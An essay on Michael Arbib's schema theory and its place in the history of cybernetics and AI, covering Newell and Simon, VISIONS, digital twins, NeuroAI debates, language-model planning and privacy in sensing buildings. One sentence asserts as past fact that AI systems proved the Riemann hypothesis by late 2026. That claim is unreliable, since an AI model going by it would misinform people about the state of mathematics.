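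Havel (2008), in *Cybernetics Still Alive*, notes this contrast with the West, where he thinks cybernetics dissolved into automata theory, control theory, computer science, AI and other fields. Arbib takes a similar view in *From cybernetics to brain theory, and more*, where he follows the classic contributions into robotics, linguistics and cognitive science. Dissolution fits the British and American evidence best, but it doesn't explain why researchers found the new fields more attractive than cybernetics. The arrival of the digital computer is a large part of the reason.

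McCarthy suggested that instead of trading recollections, historians could classify doctoral theses and AI conference papers, count them by year, and read old grant proposals alongside the agencies' memoranda. If Arbib is right about hardware, research groups should have turned to symbols soon after they gained regular use of a digital computer, whoever paid them. If funding caused the shift, the memoranda should show agencies refusing network projects that researchers still wanted to pursue. If *Perceptrons* caused it, the number of papers on networks should stay steady until 1969 and then drop. If cybernetics dissolved, its former members should appear under new labels, working on the same problems and citing the same papers.

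### The case for symbols

Newell and Simon had better reasons to believe in their theory of the mind than its suitability for serial computers. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that creates, modifies, copies and destroys expressions, which are combinations of physical patterns called symbols. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. They hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

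They treated this as an empirical claim, like the biological doctrine that all organisms consist of cells. They cited working programs as evidence of sufficiency. Within ten or fifteen years, chess programs had gone from merely playing legally to competing with serious amateurs, and other programs interpreted scenes or handled language. Their evidence for necessity came from people, whom they had recorded thinking aloud while solving problems. They built many of the mechanisms they found into the General Problem Solver. They also argued that nobody had a comparably specific alternative, because behaviourists and Gestalt psychologists had not shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

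Newell and Simon also had an answer to Arbib's complaint about serial computers. Any real system has limited resources. If it can do only a little in a short interval, one may as well treat it as doing one thing at a time, and dividing its resources becomes a scheduling problem. A serial computer can also imitate a parallel one, though slowly.

Newell and Simon's approach was partly cybernetic. Wiener and Ashby had held that what a system is made of hardly matters, and Newell and Simon applied this principle to thought. They also adapted McCulloch's question about number and man, asking what a symbol must be for intelligence to use it, and what intelligence must be to use a symbol.

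Their argument about scheduling is sound for how much a system can do. It does not explain why damage to one part of the brain impairs a patient's reaching but not her recognition of objects. To explain that, a theory has to divide the work among parts that operate together. Arbib raised this objection and had discussed it with both men at intervals since 1963. In his long 1993 review of Newell's *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he found nothing in the book, or in the tradition of the General Problem Solver, that examined distributed processing in any detail.

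### Three positions and an analogy

Arbib republished parts of that review in 2021, in reply to Augusto (2021), in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, a survey that recommends Newell and Simon's work to today's designers of robots. The review contrasts three positions:

- (a) Cognition rests on processes such as pattern recognition, search, memory and inference, which one can describe without considering what carries them out. What researchers learn by programming them on a serial computer is equally true of the human mind.
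- (b) Mood and motivation affect thought, and drugs alter mood by binding to receptors on nerve cells. No account of human cognition is therefore complete without the details of neurochemistry.
- (c) Researchers should describe cognition in terms of interacting functional units called schemas. Brain regions or neural networks may then implement the schemas, though in many cases only data on behaviour will constrain how one defines them.

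Arbib considered Newell close to (a). He called (b) "neurochemical reductionism" and did not pursue it. His own view was (c), which he offered as a research strategy that was yielding results, not as an established theory.

Arbib explained AI's split from cybernetics with a saying popular among AI researchers, that airplanes don't flap their wings. They meant that engineers can build intelligence without studying brains. Arbib replied that aerodynamics applies to both birds and planes. It provides concepts such as lift and explains how a flexible feathered wing and a rigid metal one produce lift in different ways. He wanted schemas to connect brains and computers in the same way.

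The analogy also shows what Arbib still had to supply. Schema theory has concepts meant to cover both brains and machines, but no equation like the one for lift. In steady flight, lift equals half the air density times the speed squared times the wing area times a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The formula applies to both feathered and aluminium wings, and an engineer can test it in a wind tunnel.

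### Schemas at work

A schema is a store of knowledge together with a process for using it. Perceptual schemas recognise things, and motor schemas control movements. The schema for a ball might have parameters for size, colour and speed. If two balls are in view, the system runs two copies of the schema, which Arbib calls instances, each with its own values. Every instance has an activity level. For a perceptual schema, the level represents confidence that the object is there, and for a motor schema it can represent readiness to act.

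Augusto illustrates knowledge with a hawk that dives at a rabbit, tracks it as it dodges, and tries to drive it from a bush. In Arbib's terms, a perceptual schema would keep updating the rabbit's position while motor schemas for flying and seizing used that information. Arbib calls such a combination a coordinated control program, which joins the feedback loops of cybernetics to the procedures of a computer program. Augusto grants that Newell and Simon worked mostly on tasks such as proving theorems, which need no movement.

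The same schema can control different parts of the body. *Michael A. Arbib, The Metaphorical Brain 2* (Barnden, 1998), a review of Arbib's 1989 book, describes Arbib's example of a person who writes her name on a wall with a paintbrush tied to a long pole. The writing still looks somewhat like her usual handwriting, though her muscles have never made those movements before. Arbib suggests that the brain has a general schema for the signature and separate interpreters that adapt it to the hand or the arm.

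Arbib proposed that conflicts among active schemas are resolved through cooperative computation, in which schema instances strengthen or weaken one another until a consistent group prevails, without a central controller. His main example is VISIONS, a program that interprets pictures of outdoor scenes. Each instance is a hypothesis that a certain object occupies a certain place. For example, a rounded blob could be foliage or ice cream, and the shape below it could be a trunk or a cone. The foliage and ice cream hypotheses compete to explain the same blob, while the foliage and trunk hypotheses support each other.

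In an example with invented numbers, a program must decide whether a pale area at the top of a picture is sky or water. "Sky" starts at a level of 0.5 and "water" at 0.6. At every step, each label's level falls by half of the other's previous level, and "sky" also gains 0.3 because the program has found a roof below the pale area.

| Step | Sky | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 |
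| 2 | 0.5 − 0.175 + 0.3 = 0.625 | 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 |

"Sky" ends with the higher level, although it started with the lower one. Without the roof, the levels after two steps would be 0.025 for "sky" and 0.25 for "water", so the context reverses the result. No single part of the system uses the whole picture to choose a label. A working program would need limits to stop the levels from falling below zero or growing forever.

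AI researchers had meanwhile moved in a similar direction. Arbib points to Minsky's idea of the mind as a society of agents, and to a robot controller that Rodney Brooks built in 1986 from layers of independently running modules. Neither required perception and action to pass through one central, logical model of the world.

### What counts as a schema?

Barnden, a computer scientist sympathetic to the theory, doubted that this kind of competition would work on a realistic scale. The blob that might be foliage or ice cream might also be cotton, a cloud, mashed potato or someone's hairdo. If every hypothesis competes with every other, 10 hypotheses form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. Arbib acknowledged the problem. VISIONS also failed to detect a mailbox in one picture and to recognise a white patch behind a tree as part of a house. Barnden said he had also missed both until he read Arbib's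 discussion.

He also asked how one decides where one schema ends and another begins. Arbib's model of a toad hunting prey has separate schemas for detecting a barrier, a chasm and an unobstructed path, but perhaps a single schema produces all three behaviours. Arbib gives the example of a small network that computes either AND or OR, depending on one extra input. A single threshold unit can do this if it has a threshold of 2 and three inputs, a, b and c, each with weight 1. When c is off, the unit fires only if a and b are both on. When c is on, either a or b is enough. An observer might infer two mechanisms from this behaviour, but the unit has no separate parts for AND and OR.

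Arbib would reply that experiments can test the division. If a model assigns a schema to a certain brain region, damage to that region should impair what the schema does. Barnden reports an encouraging case from Arbib's book. Karl Lashley's experiments on rats in mazes had suggested that the location of the damage hardly mattered. But when later researchers recorded the kinds of error instead of one overall score, they found that some injured rats kept turning left while others were easily distracted. However, Arbib allows a modeller to replace one schema with several when a prediction fails, which can rescue almost any model unless the new schemas lead to new predictions.

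Arbib offers no formal definition of a schema that could limit such revisions. He replies that the general notion of a program is equally vague, yet computer scientists find it useful. This is a fair defense of a framework, but it means the theory's content has to come from the individual models.

The hardest problem concerns instances, the separate copies of a schema that are active at once. Barnden (1987) argued in *The centrality of instantiations* that they are the main substance of the general theory, since the idea that the brain runs many interacting processes was hardly new. Yet it is unclear how nerve cells could run several copies of one schema together. If a network represents a ball's speed by how fast a certain neuron fires, it cannot represent two balls this way, because the neuron cannot fire at two rates at once. Similarly, a network that holds both "John loves Mary" and "Bill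 loves Sally" must not confuse them with "John loves Sally" and "Bill loves Mary".

A symbol system can do this easily by copying the symbol and storing the copy in a new place. Arbib admitted that he could not explain how neural circuits, biological or artificial, could do the equivalent. At a workshop in 1993, he suggested that instances might often be only stored settings, which a single active schema uses one at a time. Barnden saw this as a major change of view, and it would bring back some of the serial processing that Arbib had criticised in Newell and Simon.

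In his later work on how brains came to support language, to which he referred readers in 2021, Arbib asks how neurons and schemas could give rise to symbols. He did not conclude that symbols were the brain's building blocks.

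## What Arbib asks of AI today

*The metaphorical brain* (Arbib, 1972) presented AI and brain theory as the two parts of cybernetics, although AI had already turned to symbolic methods. By the time Arbib published *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* in June 2025, neural networks had become the main technology of AI, so researchers in the two fields shared a tool.

Arbib told the International Arts + Mind Lab that brain modelling and AI began to rejoin in the 1990s. He called deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, a computer-friendly method inspired by models of how brains learn. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) traces that inspiration to Rosenblatt's perceptron.

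Arbib does not, however, credit brain science with the success of deep learning. In a conversation about architecture with Ellard and colleagues, he points out that by the mid-1990s neuroscientists already had models of learning from correct answers, from rewards and from the joint activity of connected cells. Deep learning still had to wait for immense gains in computer speed and database size, and researchers had to adapt the ideas. On his account, hardware led researchers towards symbolic AI in the 1960s and later made neural networks practical.

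People disagree about how much AI still takes from neuroscience. A citation analysis on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page found that the connection is real and growing but "narrow and tool-heavy". One commentator replied that citations don't capture the ideas people carry when they move between the fields.

Arbib's 2025 paper also extends Wiener's definition of cybernetics. Arbib adds computation and coordination to control and communication, and he wants researchers to study all four between people and machines as well as within each.

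Much of the paper responds to a workshop that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held in November 2024 on NeuroAI, research that joins neuroscience and AI. One speaker, Blake Richards of the Mila institute in Quebec, shared Arbib's view of the history. In the programme, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop 2024* (2024), he calls NeuroAI "the original promise of cybernetics finally coming to fruition". He argues that AI did best when researchers found algorithms suited to parallel hardware and embraced feedback.

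Arbib comments on about half the talks, though not on that one. He complains of large gaps, saying that nobody analysed what intelligence is and almost nobody discussed how brains control movement. The format explains some of this, since speakers had only eight minutes each (Carney Institute for Brain Science, 2024).

### Does a good fit explain anything?

Arbib first recommends that researchers not let success in fitting networks to neural data distract them from finding out how the brain works. He is referring to digital twins. To make one, researchers record an animal's neurons, for example while it watches films, and train a network to predict the recordings. They can then experiment on the network instead of the animal.

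Andreas Tolias of Stanford made the case for twins at the workshop. Neuroscientists have limited ability to record and manipulate large networks of neurons in natural conditions, but they can run unlimited experiments on a twin. They can also inspect it with the tools used to interpret AI systems. Tolias wants the field to "decisively move away from traditional hypothesis-driven neuroscience" and collect large sets of neural and behavioural data across many natural tasks. Patrick Mineault, a NeuroAI researcher at the Amaranth Foundation, added that neuroscience needs such virtual experiments to keep pace with AI. An essay in The Transmitter likewise urges neuroscientists to accept the brain's complexity and train large models on vast amounts of data.

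Arbib replies that "digital twin" is a new label for a computational model, and that the speakers largely ignored decades of earlier models. He also thinks it is misleading to imitate a brain region with a network whose structure is unconstrained. He adds that even an exact copy might not help, and cites Jorge Luis Borges's story about a map as large as the country it depicts.

Two small circuits show why structure matters. Each computes the exclusive or of two inputs, a and b. Circuit 1 has a unit for "a and not b", a unit for "b and not a", and an output that fires if either unit does. Circuit 2 has a unit for "a or b", a unit for "both", and an output that fires if the "or" unit is on and the "both" unit is off. The circuits give the same answer to every input, so you cannot tell them apart from records of inputs and outputs, but they behave differently when damaged. If circuit 1 loses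 its "a and not b" unit, it responds only to b alone. If circuit 2 loses its "both" unit, it still responds to either input alone but now also fires when both are on. A twin built like circuit 1 would therefore mislead a doctor whose patient has circuit 2.

Researchers can reduce this risk by fitting their models to the activity inside a region as well as to its output, and Arbib agrees that they learn more that way. Realistic behaviour alone is weak evidence, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* illustrates. In 2026 Bing Brunton, who was on the workshop's programme, and colleagues connected a simulated fly's body to a network based on the wiring of a worm's nervous system. They trained a second network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulation walked like a fly, though no real animal combines a fly's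 body with a worm's nervous system. Two weeks earlier, the company Eon Systems had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and had shown it controlling a virtual body.

The sphinx supports Arbib's warning, but a twin that also predicts the firing of individual neurons has passed a harder test. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Meeting Summary* (2024) reports that some participants thought twins could generate hypotheses rather than serve as complete theories. That is close to Arbib's position, so his disagreement is mainly with Tolias, who would give hypotheses a smaller role from the start.

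The talk that impressed Arbib most combined a large amount of data with a simple finding. Doris Tsao of Berkeley recorded from face-recognition cells in macaques and found that the cells represent a face with 50 coordinates, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance. A scientist can understand this description and test it. For example, if a cell responds to one direction in that 50-dimensional space, changing the face at right angles to that direction should not affect the cell's firing.

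To get more results of this kind, Arbib wants to revive a database he once helped to build. It let researchers compare models by their parts, their principles and the experiments they explained, so that they could combine the strengths of two models in a third. He says it failed because it lacked the tools that AI now provides. The revived version would complement Brain-Score, which ranks models by how well they match neural data.

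### The right amount of detail

Arbib also asks researchers to treat the brain as a system of systems. The cerebral cortex, cerebellum, hippocampus and spinal cord differ in their wiring, their cell types and how their connections change with learning. He says none of the workshop speakers examined why. He points to a handbook in which Gordon Shepherd and Sten Grillner give standard circuits for 50 brain regions and look for common principles. If those principles are strong enough, engineers could design one adaptable "brain chip". Otherwise, a robot might need many specialised chips.

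More biological detail is not always better. Simulating some complex neurons could take as much circuitry for each one as many of today's artificial neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues have modelled a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and reproduced its responses to taste and part of its antenna-grooming circuit. But a few simple rules for each ant can explain how ants build a bridge with their bodies, without any neurons in the model. Giacomo Indiveri of Zurich, who designs electronics to interact with living brains, averages over groups of neurons because his devices must run on very little power.

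Arbib therefore wants to combine a structural description, based on regions and circuits, with a functional one, based on the schemas he had proposed as a bridge between brains and computers. A modeller might simulate one region in detail and represent its neighbours by schemas that specify only what they send to it and how they use its output. Arbib calls these specifications "contracts". A wrong contract could make even the detailed simulation inaccurate, because the simulated region would receive the wrong signals. Modellers would have to check the contracts against recordings from the neighbouring regions.

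### Language models, animals and intelligence

Arbib counts the ways animals survive as part of intelligence, along with language and reasoning. By one definition he discusses, an animal is intelligent if it masters survival and reproduction in a complex environment. Others reserve the word for humans, because only humans produced a Newton or a Beethoven. Arbib answers that no human has "general intelligence". People develop particular skills, such as gymnastics or woodworking, and much of their intelligence lies in the social group and in its tools, documents and buildings. Large language models store data that belongs to the group, but in his view they leave out connections that real understanding may require.

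This brings him into conflict with Evelina Fedorenko of MIT, who finds that the brain areas that process language are distinct from those used for reasoning. Scientists can study vision in mice, but not language, and the methods available for human brains have not revealed how people extract meaning from a sequence of words. Fedorenko proposes using language models as a new kind of model organism, like fruit flies and mice in biology. The models perform many language tasks at human level, and their internal activity resembles the brain's when both process the same text. Researchers could use them to test detailed hypotheses about how language develops and how injuries impair it.

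Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, concedes that nobody built AI models to explain the brain, but thinks scientists can make them more useful by adjusting them to match recordings of brain activity. Resnik, in *Are language models models?*, accepts language models as tools but rejects them as models of cognition. He considers the comparison with the brain plainly false for the physical machinery, poorly motivated for the algorithms, and doubtful even for the problem being solved. Comparing AI models to model organisms does not settle the disagreement, because philosophers also disagree about how ordinary model organisms work as scientific models, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* explains.

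Arbib has two objections to Fedorenko's programme. He believes that language grew out of the manual skills of the common ancestor of humans and the great apes, so research on living primates is relevant to language. He also argues that a language model, unlike a speaker, keeps no internal working memory of an overall plan between words. The model reads the text so far, adds a word and begins again, though he allows that one might say it recomputes the plan each time.

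In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku made such a plan while completing a rhyming couplet, choosing a rhyme in advance and composing the second line to reach it. The first line ended in "grab it". Internal features that represent the word "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and it then ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

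Arbib's remark is still partly right. The plan depends entirely on the text so far, so the model could reconstruct it at every word. In practice, the software usually saves the results of earlier steps and the model uses them as it writes, so information about the plan does carry over. A rhyme is also a short-range goal, and the experiment does not show that a model plans a whole speech this way. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them keep a longer plan in the text. None of this shows that people plan sentences by the same mechanism, and Fedorenko's proposal requires the mechanisms to be at least somewhat alike.

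The evidence is mixed on whether AI needs to learn anything from brains. By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had modelled those systems on the brain in any detail, so their success seems to show that AI can do without brain theory. In November 2026, however, Kelly and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of questions that people find easy, and found that 73% of the models' wrong answers were due to visual perception, which animals do well.

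Neither result settles the question. Arbib claims only that each field could learn from the other, whereas the proofs refute the stronger view that AI cannot reach the highest level of reasoning without copying brains. They also provide little evidence about how well a robot could catch a ball. The exam started from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the 73% partly reflects how the questions were chosen. More training images might remove the weakness without help from neuroscience. A fairer test would compare two robots with the same data and computing power, only one of which uses a principle taken from brains.

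Energy use is a better argument for studying brains. Kwabena Boahen of Stanford told the workshop that a human brain runs on about 25 watts, while a chip of the same scale built with current technology would need about 3 terawatts, as much as the whole United States uses. Arbib cautions against comparing one brain with a data centre that serves millions of people, and suggests looking at energy use per user.

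### People as cogs

The phrase "human-machine symbiosis" goes back to J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). In biology, symbiosis means two different species living in close association. Licklider hoped that people and computers would form partnerships able to think "as no human brain has ever thought", and wrote that none yet existed. Arbib published an essay on symbiosis and human freedom in 1973. He now believes that the age of symbiosis has arrived, but he is less hopeful about it than Licklider was.

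Arbib asks whether AI will enrich people's lives or turn more and more of them into "cogs in AI-dominated workplaces or social outcasts". He calls for a "recalibration of capitalism" and other social systems to support the dignity of everyone rather than a privileged few. Eight billion people will need to find meaning in their lives as machines make them easier to discard. Arbib does not specify a remedy, such as shared ownership or shorter working hours, and leaves the details to debates outside the journal.

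He is just as sceptical about taking human beings as a model for safe AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope with unfamiliar situations and explore the world safely. Arbib replies that history is full of unsafe human intelligence. He is right about history, but engineers could try to copy a person's caution in a strange place without copying human ambition or cruelty. They would still have to show that they can do this.

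Arbib is more specific about buildings that sense their occupants. His example is Ada, a room at the 2002 Swiss National Exhibition that located visitors by sight, sound and touch and lit its floor tiles to draw them into groups. His students designed a kitchen that would monitor a cook's face and voice for signs of frustration. Such a kitchen would collect intimate data. Arbib wants every device to come with clear documentation of what it can pass on, and with default settings that favour privacy over the interests of governments and corporations. He also appeals to subsidiarity, the European Union's principle that a central authority should do only what a more local one cannot do effectively. In the kitchen, this could mean analysing the cook's face inside the house and sending no data out.

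His co-authors were uneasy. Mallgrave asked who would control whom if a government could set the temperature of people's homes. Arbib replied that the same technology could adapt a home to someone who is old, blind or disabled. That is a benefit, but it does not answer Mallgrave's question. Banasiak reported that devices from different manufacturers often fail to work together, while systems from a single supplier such as Google avoid the problem. Buyers who want devices that work together may therefore end up giving one corporation the central role, contrary to Arbib's principle.

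Arbib attributes his concern with these matters largely to the neurophysiologist Curt Bell and does not say he learned it from Wiener. Yet Wiener had warned about automation's effect on work as early as 1948, when he wrote in *Cybernetics* that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the new one would devalue the human brain, at least for simpler, routine decisions. He expected that a person of average ability might eventually have nothing to sell that anyone would buy. His answer was a society based on values other than buying and selling, and he took the problem to union officials. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he compared automatic machines to slave labour and argued that workers who compete with them must accept the conditions of slaves.

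He also discussed automation and unemployment with Japanese industrialists, including the president of an asbestos company, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017). The magazine also describes his refusal to contribute to research that he feared could make weapons more destructive.

Both men concluded that a market economy would not protect people from intelligent machines. Wiener gave the clearer economic reason, which was that competition from machines would drive down wages. In his 2025 paper, Arbib makes no comparable argument about wages and does not discuss weapons. His privacy proposals address a danger that grew with networked devices, which can report on people in their kitchens.
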